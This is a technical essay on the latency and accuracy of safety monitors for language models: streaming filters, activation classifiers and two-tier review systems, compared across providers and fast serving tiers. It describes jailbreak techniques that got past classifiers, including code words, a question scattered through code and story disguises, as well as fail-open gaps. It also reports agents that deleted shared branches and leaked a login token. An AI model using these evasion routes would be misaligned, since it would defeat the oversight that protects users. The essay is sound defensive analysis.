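| Filter | Harmful answers caught | How early | Safe answers flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Streaming Content Monitor | 95 to 98% | after 18% of the answer, on average | 2 to 4% |
| SentGuard | 90.5% within two chunks, 97% within six | after 5 to 27% of the answer, depending on the test set | 7.4% on average, 15% on the worst test set |
| StreamGuard (8 billion weights) | 95.1% | 92.6% by the end of the first unsafe sentence | 4.5% |

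The rows come from different test sets, so they cannot be used to rank the filters. The Streaming Content Monitor's figures come from answers that Li and colleagues collected and labelled in the same way as its training data, which makes it look better than it is. SentGuard and StreamGuard were both run on one test, XSTest, whose safe answers resemble unsafe ones on the surface, and they wrongly flagged 4.6 and 4.5 percent of those answers respectively. An older filter that both teams also ran on XSTest wrongly flagged 3.8 percent in one paper and 4.6 percent in the other, so a gap of 0.1 percentage points does not show that either filter is better.

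The share of the answer is also a poor measure of speed, because it depends on how long the answer is. SentGuard needed 27 percent of the answer on one test set and 5 percent on another, but the amount of text it read was about the same. Yu and colleagues also report the number of tokens saved by stopping early, and combining the two figures shows that the filter read between 16 and 23 tokens on all five test sets before reaching a verdict.

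Twenty tokens is about fifteen words, which is hardly enough for an answer to do much harm. SentGuard also reads the user's question, so in many of these cases it is probably reacting to a model that has started to comply with a harmful request. The other test sets are similar. In the set Kavumba and colleagues used for timing, the unsafe sentence is the first sentence in 91 percent of cases. In FineHarm, only 160 of the 12,837 harmful answers came from a harmless prompt. The published figures therefore mostly describe answers that are harmful from the start. They are weaker evidence about an answer that becomes harmful only after three pages, or about an agent that picks up a planted instruction halfway through its work.

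On a fast tier, such early detection helps less than it seems to if the text is sent to the user immediately, because at 750 tokens per second the model writes more text during SentGuard's check than the filter needed to read. If a buffer holds the text, the designer can use larger chunks or a higher k to reduce false alarms, and nobody will notice the added delay.

### Setting the alarm threshold

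False alarms matter because almost all traffic is harmless. If one answer in a thousand is harmful, a filter that flags 2.3 percent of safe answers stops 23 of them for each harmful one it catches, and a filter that flags 7.4 percent stops 74. Most filters produce a score, and the operator picks the threshold that triggers an alarm. A threshold copied from a paper may trigger alarms at a different rate on other traffic.

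Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026), in *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, show how to choose a threshold that does carry one. The operator collects answers that people have judged to be safe and runs the filter over each from beginning to end. An answer counts as flagged if its safety score falls below the threshold at any point, so the method already allows for the repeated checks. For n safe answers, of which m are flagged, the operator takes the strictest threshold that satisfies

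(m + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ ε

where ε is the highest acceptable false-alarm rate. With 199 safe answers and a limit of 5 percent, the threshold may flag at most nine of them. The expected false-alarm rate on new traffic then stays at or below 5 percent.

That guarantee holds on average over many samples, so an unlucky sample can still give a bad threshold. A stricter version lets the operator cap the chance of a bad threshold, but it needs more data and sets a more lenient threshold. To limit false alarms to 5 percent, the basic method needs at least 19 safe answers. The stricter version needs at least 59 if the operator accepts a 5 percent chance of a bad threshold, and far more to catch much harm.

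The guarantee depends on new traffic resembling the sample. Moving a service to a fast tier may change the chunk size, the model, or the kind of customer. Any of these changes can shift the scores, so the operator needs to set the threshold again. The same method can limit missed harm instead of false alarms, but then it no longer controls the false alarm rate. I would not rely on that version against attackers, who have good reason to write prompts unlike those in the sample.

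A limit on false alarms also doesn't guarantee that the filter catches most of the harm. Schirmer and colleagues applied the method to FineHarm with the filter that Li and colleagues had trained for it, and caught nearly all the harmful answers. On conversations in which testers had tried to provoke an Anthropic model, they used Llama Guard, a general-purpose filter from Meta, and caught fewer than 80 percent. They also tried a signal that requires no extra computation, the probability the model gives to each token it writes. In a test on wrong answers to mathematics problems, with false alarms limited to about 30 percent, this signal caught about half the errors, while a separate checking model caught more than 90 percent. The signal is therefore a poor substitute for a checking model, even though it would be easier to use on a fast tier, where a second model struggles to keep up.

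### What the cloud providers offer

Companies that rent out models usually supply a filter with them, and the customer chooses whether it holds text back until the check is done. By default, Microsoft's Azure collects a stretch of text, checks it, and releases it in one piece. The alternative, Asynchronous Filter, sends each token immediately and checks in parallel. According to Microsoft's *Content streaming*, the filter's warning is guaranteed to arrive within about 1,000 characters of the offending text. The stream then stops, and the customer's application has to remove what it has already shown.

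A thousand characters is about 170 words, or 220 tokens. A model takes 4.4 seconds to write that much at 50 tokens per second and 0.3 seconds at 750. Microsoft states the limit in characters, so a faster model does not expose more text as long as the guarantee holds. However, at 750 tokens per second the filter has a fifteenth of the time to meet it.

Microsoft recommends the blocking mode for customer-facing chatbots in regulated industries and the parallel mode for uses such as internal developer tools. It also warns that its promise to cover copyright claims against customers may not extend to protected text that the parallel filter flags late. In 2024, Microsoft's *Content filtering* described the parallel mode as a preview for approved customers. Any customer can now switch it on, and some do so purely for speed. AI SDK's *Azure OpenAI Slow to Stream*, a help page for developers, repeats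 users' advice to fix slow, uneven output by switching to the parallel mode, and that part of the page treats the mode as a performance setting. Even in the blocking mode, an answer goes through unfiltered if the filter fails to finish in time, according to Microsoft's *Content filtering overview*.

Amazon Bedrock, the AWS service for running models, offers the same choice, again with blocking as the default. AWS's *Configure streaming response behavior to filter content* gives no limit on how much text can appear before the parallel filter detects a problem. The parallel mode also cannot mask sensitive information, such as a card number, because it has already been sent.

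For agents on Bedrock, AWS's *StreamingConfigurations* (2026) gives a default interval of 50 characters, or about 11 tokens, between checks. Each answer is therefore checked four or five times per second at 50 tokens per second, and nearly 70 times per second at 750. Customers can lengthen the interval. Kong's *AI AWS Guardrails Policy* describes a similar setting for a gateway between an application and the model, with an example of 50 tokens, and notes that a smaller buffer rejects bad text sooner but requires more calls to the filter.

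NVIDIA's NeMo Guardrails, a toolkit that companies run themselves, checks the complete answer unless the developer turns streaming on. NVIDIA's *Stream Smarter and Safer* suggests chunks of 200 to 256 tokens where the filter needs context, for instance to detect invented facts, and 128 where delay matters more. With smaller chunks, the filter may miss a violation that runs from one chunk into the next, so it rereads the last 50 tokens before each chunk. If the evidence is spread over more text than the chunk and those 50 tokens, the filter never processes it all at once. SentGuard avoids this by rereading the whole answer so far at each check.

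The stream_first setting in NeMo Guardrails controls whether the reader sees text before or after it is checked. NVIDIA's example turns it on and uses chunks of 200 tokens, so about 150 words can reach the reader before the filter starts. Operators have much less reason to show unchecked text on a fast tier, because a model writing 750 tokens per second finishes the first chunk in 0.27 seconds.

### Readers, listeners and software

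A late objection from a safety check can still be useful if a person is reading the text, and faster writing lets the check finish before the reader has got as far. A person reading 250 words a minute needs two minutes for a 500-word answer, which a model running at 750 tokens per second writes in 0.9 seconds. An application can show the opening lines as soon as a quick filter has passed them and hold back the rest. If a slower reviewing model then takes 2.6 seconds to judge the complete answer, it finishes when the reader is about 15 words in. At 50 tokens per second, the same reviewer would finish when the reader was 66 words in, because the model takes 13 seconds to write the answer.

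Messages in Azure's parallel mode include a position marking how far the filter has checked the text. An application can create its own hold-back buffer by showing only the text up to that position, so it has nothing to retract if the filter flags a problem.

Readers sometimes skip to the conclusion, though, or copy a block of code without reading it. An application can disable the copy button until the last check finishes, but a reader who scrolls ahead will have to wait or see unchecked text. Removing text after it has been displayed helps only if the reader has not yet reached it.

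Speech is slower than reading, at roughly 150 words a minute, and listeners cannot skip ahead. An application also cannot take back a spoken sentence the way it can delete one from a screen. A 150-word reply is about 200 tokens, which take 4 seconds to write at 50 tokens per second. Few callers would put up with that much silence, so a voice service at standard speed has to start speaking before the model has finished writing the reply. At 750 tokens per second, the reply is ready in 0.27 seconds, and the service can check all of it before it starts speaking.

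Text-to-speech companies must also choose between blocking and parallel checks. In one version of its *Content Policy*, Speechify promises that it always decides whether to refuse a streaming request before sending the first byte of audio. In another version, it says that if a request is refused after the audio has started playing, the audio ends early. A developer who relied on the first version would have no plan for audio that stops mid-sentence.

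Some models produce speech directly, so a text filter can check only a transcript of their output. Yu and colleagues, who tested SentGuard only on text, point out that harmful content in audio can unfold without clear sentence boundaries, so a filter for it would need different chunks and different training data. Microsoft says Azure's standard filter does not cover audio models such as Whisper.

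A program that processes an answer as it arrives uses each piece before a parallel filter can flag it, and the text cannot then be withdrawn. A person would need 40 seconds to read 1,000 characters, but a program can store them in a database immediately. Only a blocking check can protect recipients of this kind.

Blocking output until it has been checked often does little harm when a program will use it, because most programs cannot do anything with half an answer. A program that reads structured data usually needs the closing bracket, and a compiler needs the complete file. The check therefore fits naturally just before the finished piece is used. For generated code, HKU SPACE's *Best practices for applying Amazon Bedrock Guardrails to code generation workflows*, a repost of AWS guidance, recommends a "pre-commit hook", which runs before a change enters the project's shared record, over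 scanning the code continuously as the model writes it. On a fast tier, this also avoids dozens of checks per second on code that the model may rewrite a moment later.

The application builder is better placed than the provider to decide how long to hold the text and where, because the builder can tell whether a person or a program is reading it and the provider often cannot.

### Models that write many tokens at once

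The filters described so far are designed for text written from left to right. Diffusion language models instead start with a stretch of blanks, fill in many of them in one pass, and complete the rest over further passes, in whatever order the model is most confident about. Some can also change words they filled in earlier. Inception's Mercury and Google's experimental Gemini Diffusion work this way, which is fast because one pass produces many tokens.

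A filter that scores each new token doesn't fit obviously into this process, because halfway through, the text may have an ending but no middle. None of the three filters was trained on text with gaps, so their scores on such drafts would be unreliable until someone retrained and tested them. The rule of stopping after k flagged tokens is also no longer gradual, because a single pass can fill in ten harmful words at once.

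How a filter can check the text depends on whether the model works on the whole answer or on one block at a time. Many designs finish a block, after which it no longer changes, and then move on to the next. A chunk filter can treat each finished block like any other chunk. The filter has to be quick, because a model that writes 1,000 tokens per second in blocks of 32 finishes one every 32 milliseconds, slightly less time than SentGuard takes for a check. If the model instead completes the whole answer together, there is no stream to interrupt, and a single check on the finished text delays the reader only by the time the check takes.

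Drafts could also help a filter, because an early draft of a whole answer shows roughly how it will end. StreamGuard has to estimate this from sampled continuations. A filter trained on drafts might stop a harmful answer several passes before completion. If it approved a draft, later passes could still change the words, so the finished text would need another check before anyone received it.

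## Making the first check cheap and pausing for a slower one

A filter that reads text has to process words the model has already processed. An activation classifier skips most of that work by using the numbers the model computed while writing. It needs so little extra computation that a provider can run it on every request. It also flags far too many harmless requests for the provider to block everything it flags, so the provider sends flagged cases to a slower, more accurate model. On a fast tier, this second check barely changes the average wait, but a flagged answer can take several times as long as an unflagged one.

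### What an activation classifier computes

A language model passes each token through a stack of layers, typically several dozen. Each layer produces several thousand numbers for the token, known as activations, which reflect the word, the text before it and what is likely to come next. Text about making a nerve agent tends to produce a different pattern of activations from text about baking bread, and a weighted sum can often pick up the difference:

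z = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b

The x values are the activations for one token. Training sets the weights w and the constant b from labelled examples, and leaves the language model itself unchanged. A second formula turns the score z into a probability of harm:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

A score of 0 gives 50 percent, a score of 3 gives 95 percent, and a score of −3 gives 5 percent.

In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) calculate the computation needed to check a model with 46 layers and 4,096 activations per layer. A detector that reads all of these activations needs about 377,000 operations per token, while a separate filter with 4 billion weights needs about 8 billion, more than 20,000 times as many. The detector's weights would fill less than 0.4 megabytes, which fast memory can deliver in a twentieth of a microsecond. A model writing 750 tokens per second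 takes 1,333 microseconds per token, so the detector adds almost no delay even if starting the calculation takes much longer than doing it.

The score for a single token is unreliable, since a word like "toxin" can push it up in an ordinary biology lesson. During training, Cunningham and colleagues therefore average the scores of the latest 16 tokens. If one token scores 10 and the other fifteen score −2, the average is −1.25, or a 22 percent probability of harm. If all sixteen score 1, the average is 1, or 73 percent. In use, they replace this with a moving average s, which requires storing only one number between tokens:

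s (new) = α × z + (1 − α) × s (old)

Here α is a fraction that sets how much the newest token counts.

Averaging delays the alarm by a set number of tokens, so the delay is shorter when the model generates text faster. A sixteen-token delay lasts 320 milliseconds at 50 tokens per second and 21 milliseconds at 750, but the model writes twelve words during the delay at either speed.

Each training label applies to a whole exchange, but the detector has to score every token. If two answers open with the same harmless paragraph about fertiliser and only one goes on to explain how to build a bomb, ordinary training would treat the shared paragraph as harmful in one case and harmless in the other, and push its score towards 50 percent. Cunningham and colleagues instead weight each token's error in proportion to e^z, where z is the averaged score. A token that scores 3 then counts about 400 times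 as much as one that scores −3, so the detector can rate the opening as harmless with almost no penalty in the harmful exchange. The same weighting heavily penalises a confident alarm in a harmless exchange, which suits streamed text because one alarm cuts off everything after it.

A detector that reads every layer of Claude Sonnet 4 missed about 1.4 percent of the attacks in a test on about 7,000 exchanges in which people had tried to get past safeguards. Each classifier in the comparison was set to flag 0.1 percent of WildChat, a public collection of ordinary chatbot conversations. The detector did better than a small separate classifier and almost as well as one built from Claude Haiku 4.5, though it flagged more harmless scientific questions. It did worse when it read fewer layers or when the averaging or the weighting was left out. The 1.4 percent may be too low, because an attack counted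 as stopped if the detector flagged it at any point, even after some harmful text had appeared.

### From Constitutional Classifiers to a cheaper successor

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes an Anthropic system that used separate language models, one trained to check prompts and another to score the answer after every token. The researchers wrote a "constitution", a list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content, which other models used to generate the training examples. The system was meant to stop universal jailbreaks, prompting methods that get past a model's safeguards on most questions in a dangerous field, such as chemical weapons.

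Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a prototype and offered rewards of up to $15,000. In more than 3,000 hours, nobody got it to answer all ten test questions in even half the detail that an unguarded model would give. One apparent success exploited a fault in the serving software, which sent up to 128 more tokens (nearly 100 words) after the classifier had triggered. A fast tier makes this kind of fault worse. If the order to stop takes 100 milliseconds to reach the server that sends the text, the server sends 5 more tokens at 50 tokens per second and 75 more at 750.

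*Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Anthropic's summary of the work, reports that the prototype refused too many harmless requests and used too much computing power. A later version with smaller classifiers refused over 95 percent of a set of jailbreak attempts, while the model alone refused 14 percent. It raised the cost of running the model by 23.7 percent and refusals on real traffic by 0.38 percentage points. The 3,000 hours of human attacks tested only the prototype.

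Attackers then found ways around the two-classifier design. Some scattered a forbidden question through a computer program and had the model reassemble it. Others told the model to use code words, such as "food flavorings" for chemicals, so that the answer looked harmless to a classifier that checked only the answer. These tricks also made the model less capable. Claude Opus 4's score on a set of hard science questions fell from 74 percent to 32 percent under one such attack and 49 percent under another.

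Cunningham and colleagues responded with a single classifier that reads the answer together with the prompt. It was harder to fool but cost 50% more to run. To save money, they put a smaller classifier in front of a larger one, and later replaced the smaller one with an activation classifier. The table compares the four systems. A serious jailbreak is one that got detailed answers to more than five of eight test questions.

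| System | Relative computing cost | Serious jailbreaks found | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for prompt and answer | 100 | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
| One classifier for prompt and answer together | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Activation classifier, then a larger one | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

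In the final system, the activation classifier escalates about 5.5 percent of traffic to the larger classifier, which is built from Claude Haiku 4.5. The larger classifier scores those exchanges, and the system combines the two scores with weights of 0.55 and 0.45. Keeping the first score helps because the two classifiers tend to make different mistakes. Anthropic estimates that the system adds about 1 percent to the computation.

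The final system clearly uses much less computation, but the evidence that it is harder to break is weaker. At the rate for the two-classifier design, attackers would have found about 3.7 serious jailbreaks in 198,000 attempts. If discoveries were independent, attackers would still find one or none by chance about 12 percent of the time at that rate, and about half the time at the rate for the system with two separate classifiers in sequence. The figures support the claim that the activation classifier greatly reduced computation without making the system noticeably easier to break.

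Most of the improvement in refusals came before the activation classifier, which replaced a system that refused slightly less often. Cunningham and colleagues compare their refusal rate of 0.05 percent with the 0.38 percent from 2025, but their own version of the older design had a rate of only 0.073 percent.

### Finding a short attack in a very long prompt

Google DeepMind has also deployed activation classifiers to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) studied detectors that read the prompt, so their results apply to the input check. Faster decoding does not reduce the time available for that check.

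The main difficulty was prompt length. Gemini 2.5 Flash accepts prompts of up to about a million tokens, so an attacker can hide a short request among entire code libraries. If 100 harmful tokens score 5 each and 900,000 harmless ones score −1, the average is still −1 to two decimal places, and a detector that averages the whole prompt misses the request. A detector that uses the highest score will find it, but with a million harmless tokens there are also a million chances of a false alarm.

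Kramár and colleagues settled on a compromise that uses the highest average over any ten consecutive tokens. Their detector first passes the activations through a small neural network, then weights the tokens within each window. This is more elaborate than the linear formula but still takes very little compute. They trained the detector only on short prompts because training on long ones cost 22 times as much.

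| Method | Long attacks missed | Long harmless prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Linear score, averaged over the prompt | 99% | 0.5% |
| Linear score, highest moving average | 1.7% | 13.6% |
| Highest single-token scores | 0.4% | 7.8% |
| Highest ten-token average | 3.0% | 1.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash as the classifier | 6.1% | 0.7% |

The moving average resembles the one Anthropic uses, and here it flagged more than one in eight harmless prompts. So a method can work on chat-length text and fail on the huge inputs that coding agents read. Anthropic's detector might not do as badly, since it is trained differently.

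Kramár and colleagues also combined the detector with a language model, using two thresholds. The system lets a prompt through if its score is below the lower threshold, treats it as an attack if the score is above the upper one, and sends it to the language model if the score is in between. Sending about 8 percent of prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a lower overall error than using the detector or Flash alone, though the error margins overlap. Such a combination can match Flash at about one-fiftieth of its cost. An upper threshold would also suit a fast tier, because only doubtful prompts would have to wait for review.

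When Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrote prompts to disguise the attack as part of a story, the chosen detector missed 42 percent of them and Flash missed 21 percent. Kramár and colleagues state that their methods do not significantly reduce the success of attacks that adapt to the defence.

### Reusing the module that drafts tokens

A linear detector scores each token separately and combines the scores only by taking an average or maximum. A separate language model can relate distant parts of a text to each other, but it is expensive to run. Anthropic estimated in 2025 that using Claude 3.5 Haiku to filter Claude 3.5 Sonnet added about 25 percent to the cost. It also explored reusing the main model's computation and adding only one layer's worth of work.

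Models that use speculative decoding may already have such a layer. In several recent open models, the draft model is a single extra layer that reads the main model's activations and predicts the next few tokens. It relates each new token to all the earlier ones and keeps its results for them in memory. Zhang, Zhang and Shmatikov (2026) turn this layer into a classifier in *Speculative Probing*.

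Normally, the layer combines the main model's latest activations with a representation of the next token. Zhang and colleagues replace the token with a list of numbers trained for one question, such as whether a prompt is unsafe. They run the layer once and apply a linear formula to its output. For a model with 9 billion weights, they train only about 8,200 numbers. Repeating the step two or five times, with a new trained list each time, usually changes accuracy by only one or two percentage points.

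A check of this kind takes about as much work as drafting one more token. It reads only text that the large model has already accepted, and it discards its temporary results so they cannot affect the next draft. Several classifiers can share the same stored state, and Zhang and colleagues estimate that each one adds less than 1 percent to the computation. They compare methods by counting operations rather than timing them, so a provider would still need to measure the delay on its own hardware.

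On a test of prompts in several languages, the best version of the reused layer, used with the 27-billion-weight Qwen3.5 model, was right 78.2 percent of the time. Half the prompts were unsafe, so guessing would score 50 percent. GPT-5.4-mini, a small general model, scored 78.1 percent, and two dedicated filters with 8 billion weights each scored 74.5 and 67.3 percent. With 500 test prompts, the margin of error is nearly four points, and the reused layer had the advantage of training on data from the same collection. The result is evidence that the layer can match classifiers that need much more computation, but not that it beats them.

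Results on another test set are a better guide to real use. Zhang and colleagues ran detectors trained for the 9-billion-weight model on a different set of unsafe prompts, without retraining them. The reused layer scored 79 percent, about the same as before. Their version of the highest-token detector from the Gemini work fell from 80.5 to 69 percent.

An accuracy of 78 percent is still too low for blocking prompts. If the errors fall equally on safe and unsafe prompts, the layer would flag 22 percent of safe prompts like these. It could serve as a first check if its threshold can be set to suit real traffic. This check also depends on a good draft layer. On MiniCPM4.1, whose draft layer was added after the main training, accuracy was about 65 percent, although the weaker main model may explain part of the gap.

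### How OpenAI pauses an answer for review

OpenAI introduced activation classifiers in July 2026 with GPT-5.6 Sol and Terra, the two more capable models in that family. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the system pauses an answer as it streams if the model's activations suggest that it may be about to produce harmful content. A separate check then decides whether the content is harmful. If it is, the system blocks the answer, and if not, the stream resumes.

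The slower check starts only after an alarm and then blocks the text, so users whose answers aren't flagged never wait for it. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) says a larger reasoning model reviews the conversation and its context in these flagged cases. The larger model can therefore consider earlier messages that might explain, for example, why someone is asking about a security flaw.

OpenAI applies the pause only to higher-risk uses. It also scans all conversations for dangerous biology, chemistry and cybersecurity with a two-tier system. The first tier is a set of fast classifiers that detect only whether the conversation concerns one of these topics. Some read activations, and others are updated versions of older topic classifiers. If any one of them flags a conversation, it goes to the second tier, the safety reasoner. This model is similar to gpt-oss-safeguard, which OpenAI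 released for judging content against a written policy. It determines what type of threat, if any, the answer poses and blocks answers of the high-risk types.

It is easier for the first tier to detect a topic than to detect harm. An attacker may be able to make a request look innocent, but it is harder to get useful help with a virus without discussing biology. However, biology students also trigger the first tier, so the safety reasoner has to handle much more harmless traffic than it would if the first tier were trained to detect harm.

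OpenAI tested the two-tier system for GPT-5.6 on deliberately difficult cases. The system caught 94.8 percent of high-risk biology cases and 80.6 percent of high-risk cybersecurity cases. In cybersecurity, checking only the prompt caught 74.9 percent and checking only the answer caught 79.8 percent. If the overall figure counts cases caught by either check, adding the prompt check gained less than one percentage point, because the two checks mostly miss the same cases. Two independent checks would give much more protection.

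The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, found universal jailbreaks for cybersecurity in every round of testing before the launch, often within hours. Its testers could see the safety reasoner's written reasoning and the classifiers' verdicts, which ordinary attackers cannot see. OpenAI worked to fix the reported jailbreaks, but AISI expected further testing to find similar ones.

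OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) says Astra uses the same pause and two-tier system, with newly trained activation classifiers. Four private testing companies found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria for a serious one. Astra's misalignment monitor is a separate system and does not hold text back.

### What a pause costs on a fast tier

Suppose the first check pauses 1 percent of requests and each review takes 3 seconds. These figures are assumptions, not OpenAI's, but 3 seconds is close to the 2.6 calculated earlier for a reviewing model on ordinary GPUs. The average added delay is the share of requests paused times the length of the review:

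0.01 × 3 s = 30 ms

At 750 tokens per second, a 525-token answer takes 0.7 seconds. If 1 percent of answers pause for 3 seconds, those answers take 3.7 seconds, more than five times as long, while the rest still take 0.7. Spread evenly across all answers, the delay would be 30 milliseconds each, which would be hard to notice. At 50 tokens per second, the same answer takes 10.5 seconds, and a pause extends it to 13.5, an increase of less than a third.

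| Requests paused | Average added delay | Increase at 750 tokens/s | Increase at 50 tokens/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 3 ms | 0.4% | 0.03% |
| 1% | 30 ms | 4% | 0.3% |
| 5.5% | 165 ms | 24% | 1.6% |
| 10% | 300 ms | 43% | 2.9% |

The 5.5 percent row uses the share of traffic that Anthropic's activation classifier escalates. If each of those escalations causes a 3-second pause, a first check that suits a standard tier can make the average answer on a fast tier take nearly a quarter longer.

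A flagged answer on the fast tier can still arrive sooner than an unflagged one on the cheaper standard tier. The 525-token answer takes 3.7 seconds on the fast tier, including the pause for the slower check, and 10.5 seconds on the standard tier without a pause. The two times are equal at about 160 tokens, and for shorter answers the flagged customer on the fast tier waits longer.

The pause can also delay the answer less if the model keeps writing into a hold-back buffer during the review. OpenAI refers in one place to pausing the stream and in another to pausing generation, and the difference matters mainly at low speed. Suppose the alarm comes a fifth of the way through the answer. At 50 tokens per second, the review ends after 5.1 seconds, while the model is still writing, and the complete answer arrives after 10.5 seconds, the same as without a pause. At 750 tokens per second, the model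 finishes long before the reviewer does, and the answer arrives after 3.14 seconds instead of 3.7.

Running the reviewer on faster hardware helps more. By the earlier calculation, the same reviewing model would take 0.45 seconds on Cerebras wafers, which would cut the time for a flagged answer to about 1.15 seconds. A provider that sells Ultrafast speed therefore has a good reason to reserve some of its fast hardware for reviews.

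Pauses also fall unevenly on customers. If alarms were independent, an agent making 100 calls in a row at a 1 percent rate would have a 63 percent chance of at least one pause. One pause would extend 70 seconds of writing to 73. In practice, alarms cluster around certain kinds of work. Companies advertise fast tiers for defending networks during cyberattacks, but an engineer doing that work could trigger the cybersecurity detector on every call. The same 100 calls would then take over six minutes. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) warns that extra checks can slow, pause or stop legitimate work, including defensive security work and long-running agent tasks. A provider should therefore report pauses by customer and type of work, because a service with a low average pause rate can still be unusable for some customers.

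Reviews also need enough machines. If a service receives 1,000 requests per second and pauses 1 percent of them for a 3-second review, about 30 reviews are running at any time. Agents on a fast tier send requests more often. An agent that writes for 10.5 seconds and then runs a tool for one second makes a request every 11.5 seconds, but on a fast tier at 750 tokens per second it makes one every 1.7 seconds. The same number of agents would need about 200 simultaneous reviews. If the provider has capacity for only 30, flagged requests will queue and the pauses will grow. The provider must then either fail open, which releases text that a detector has flagged, or fail closed, which blocks mostly harmless answers.

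### What the slower check never receives

The second check can correct a false alarm, but it cannot find harm that the first check missed. If the first check catches a share r₁ of harmful requests and the second catches a share r₂ of the harmful requests it receives, together they catch

r₁ × r₂

Suppose 100 requests in a million are harmful. The first check catches 90 percent of them and wrongly flags 1 percent of harmless requests. The second check, which receives only flagged requests, catches 95 percent of the harmful ones and wrongly blocks 2 percent of the harmless ones. Together they stop about 86 of the 100 harmful requests. A perfect second check would raise this only to 90, because the first check misses the other ten.

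The provider can catch more by lowering the first threshold, at the cost of more pauses. The rates in the table are illustrative.

| First check | Requests paused | Average added delay | Harmful requests stopped | Harmless requests blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catches 75%, flags 0.2% of harmless | about 2,100 | 6 ms | 71 | 40 |
| Catches 90%, flags 1% of harmless | about 10,100 | 30 ms | 86 | 200 |
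| Catches 98%, flags 5% of harmless | about 50,100 | 150 ms | 93 | 1,000 |

Moving from the middle setting to the most sensitive one stops about eight more harmful requests, but it also pauses 40,000 more people and blocks 800 more harmless requests. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much harm the eight requests could cause. A provider might accept this trade-off for biological weapons but not for mild rudeness, which is a reason to use separate detectors with separate thresholds.

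Commercial pressure on a fast tier favors a higher threshold, because the most sensitive setting adds 21 percent to a 0.7-second answer and raising the threshold removes most of that delay. The harmful requests that then get through don't appear in the pause statistics. To find them, the provider has to send a random sample of unflagged requests to the slower model as well, which it can do after the answer has gone out, without delaying anyone. The sample has to be large when harm is rare, because in the middle setting only about one unflagged request in 100,000 is harmful. Deliberately adding known attacks gives a quicker measurement, but only for attacks someone has already thought of.

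A stricter system can also refuse more legitimate requests outright. The testing organisation SecureBio sent harmful and harmless biology requests to OpenAI's models with their safeguards switched on. Astra refused 82.9 percent of the harmful requests, up from 66.2 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol, but it allowed 95.3 percent of the harmless ones, down from 99 percent. These figures include refusals by the model itself, so the checks account for only part of the change. OpenAI lets users of ChatGPT and Codex retry a blocked GPT-5.6 request on a less capable model, which gives people with legitimate questions another way to get an answer.

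Attackers need to get past only one of the two stages. If they can disguise a request from the first check, the quality of the second makes no difference. Faster serving may also help them find a disguise. Anthropic's final test took about 1,736 hours for 198,000 attempts, or about 32 seconds per attempt. If much of that time was spent waiting for answers, the same search would take fewer hours on a fast tier. Limiting flagged attempts per account would slow the search down again.

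### A detector for every model and every chip

A provider can use the same text filter with a new model, because text has the same meaning whichever model wrote it. An activation classifier works only with the model it was trained on, because the 2,000th number in a layer of one model has no particular relation to the 2,000th number in another. OpenAI trains and tunes its classifiers separately for each model. A provider can reuse the labelled conversations, but it has to run the new model on them, retrain the classifier and set new thresholds. Zhang and colleagues needed thousands of labelled examples for each task. Cunningham and colleagues found that about a quarter of their training data was enough and that more did not help, so retraining need not take as much data as the original training did.

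Frequent releases make this regular work, and a smaller model sold for its speed needs its own detector. GPT-5.6 Luna, the fastest model in OpenAI's GPT-5.6 family, had no activation classifiers and relied on the older topic classifiers for the first tier. GPT-6 Luna has the same safeguards. A customer who switches to a smaller model for speed can therefore lose one of the checks without changing any safety setting.

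A fast tier that runs the same model on different chips is an easier case. Cerebras (2026) says its version of GPT-5.6 Sol has the same architecture, weights and numerical precision as the standard one, so the same detector should work in principle. Different hardware can still add numbers in a different order and produce slightly different activations, so the provider should run the same test conversations on both systems and compare the detector's scores. If a fast tier stores its weights at lower precision, the differences will be larger and the detector's threshold may need to change.

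The serving software also has to give the detector access to the activations on every type of chip. Cerebras spreads a model's layers over several wafers, so no single wafer holds all the activations that an all-layer detector reads. Because the detector's formula is linear, each wafer can calculate the weighted sum for its own layers and pass on a single number, and the last wafer can add up the total. A detector that reads only one middle layer, like the ones for Gemini, needs access to just one wafer. The reused draft layer is harder to support because the fast system must include that layer and its stored state for the whole conversation. If GPUs process the prompt and wafers write the answer, that state also has to move between them.

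OpenAI lists its activation classifiers by model, not by chip or service tier. A customer whose safety case depends on these classifiers should ask OpenAI to confirm that they run on Ultrafast, and whether the threshold and review time are the same as on standard service. Customers can't run their own activation classifiers on a closed model, because commercial APIs return text and not activations. They can add checks only on the text and on what their software does with it. A company that runs an open model on its own machines can train its own activation detector.

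## Checking what agents do before or after they act

The main risk with an agent comes from what the harness, the software around the model, does with the model's text. At each step, the model writes some reasoning and a tool call, which is a structured request such as "run this command" or "send this message". The harness carries out the request and adds the result to the model's input for the next step.

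An application can delete a harmful sentence before anyone reads it, but a tool call takes effect as soon as the harness runs it, and interrupting the model afterward does not undo it. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives examples from the company's log of internal incidents. Agents deleted branches of a shared code repository after misinterpreting an instruction, uploaded an engineer's login token to a computing cluster, and tried to run changes against a production database.

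With faster generation, a blocking check takes up a larger share of the agent's working time, and the agent can take more steps before a parallel check finishes.

### Steps taken before a verdict

Suppose an agent writes k tokens per step at v tokens per second, and each tool call takes t seconds. If the monitor lag is L seconds, the number of steps the agent takes before the verdict is

n = L / (k/v + t)

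The table uses steps of 400 tokens and tool calls of 2 seconds.

| Generation speed | Time per step | Steps in 60 seconds | Steps in 30 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 tokens/s | 10 s | 6 | 180 |
| 300 tokens/s | 3.3 s | 18 | 540 |
| 750 tokens/s | 2.5 s | 24 | about 710 |

An agent whose model writes 15 times as fast takes only about four times as many steps in the same time, because its tools run no faster. Even an infinitely fast model would take only five times as many.

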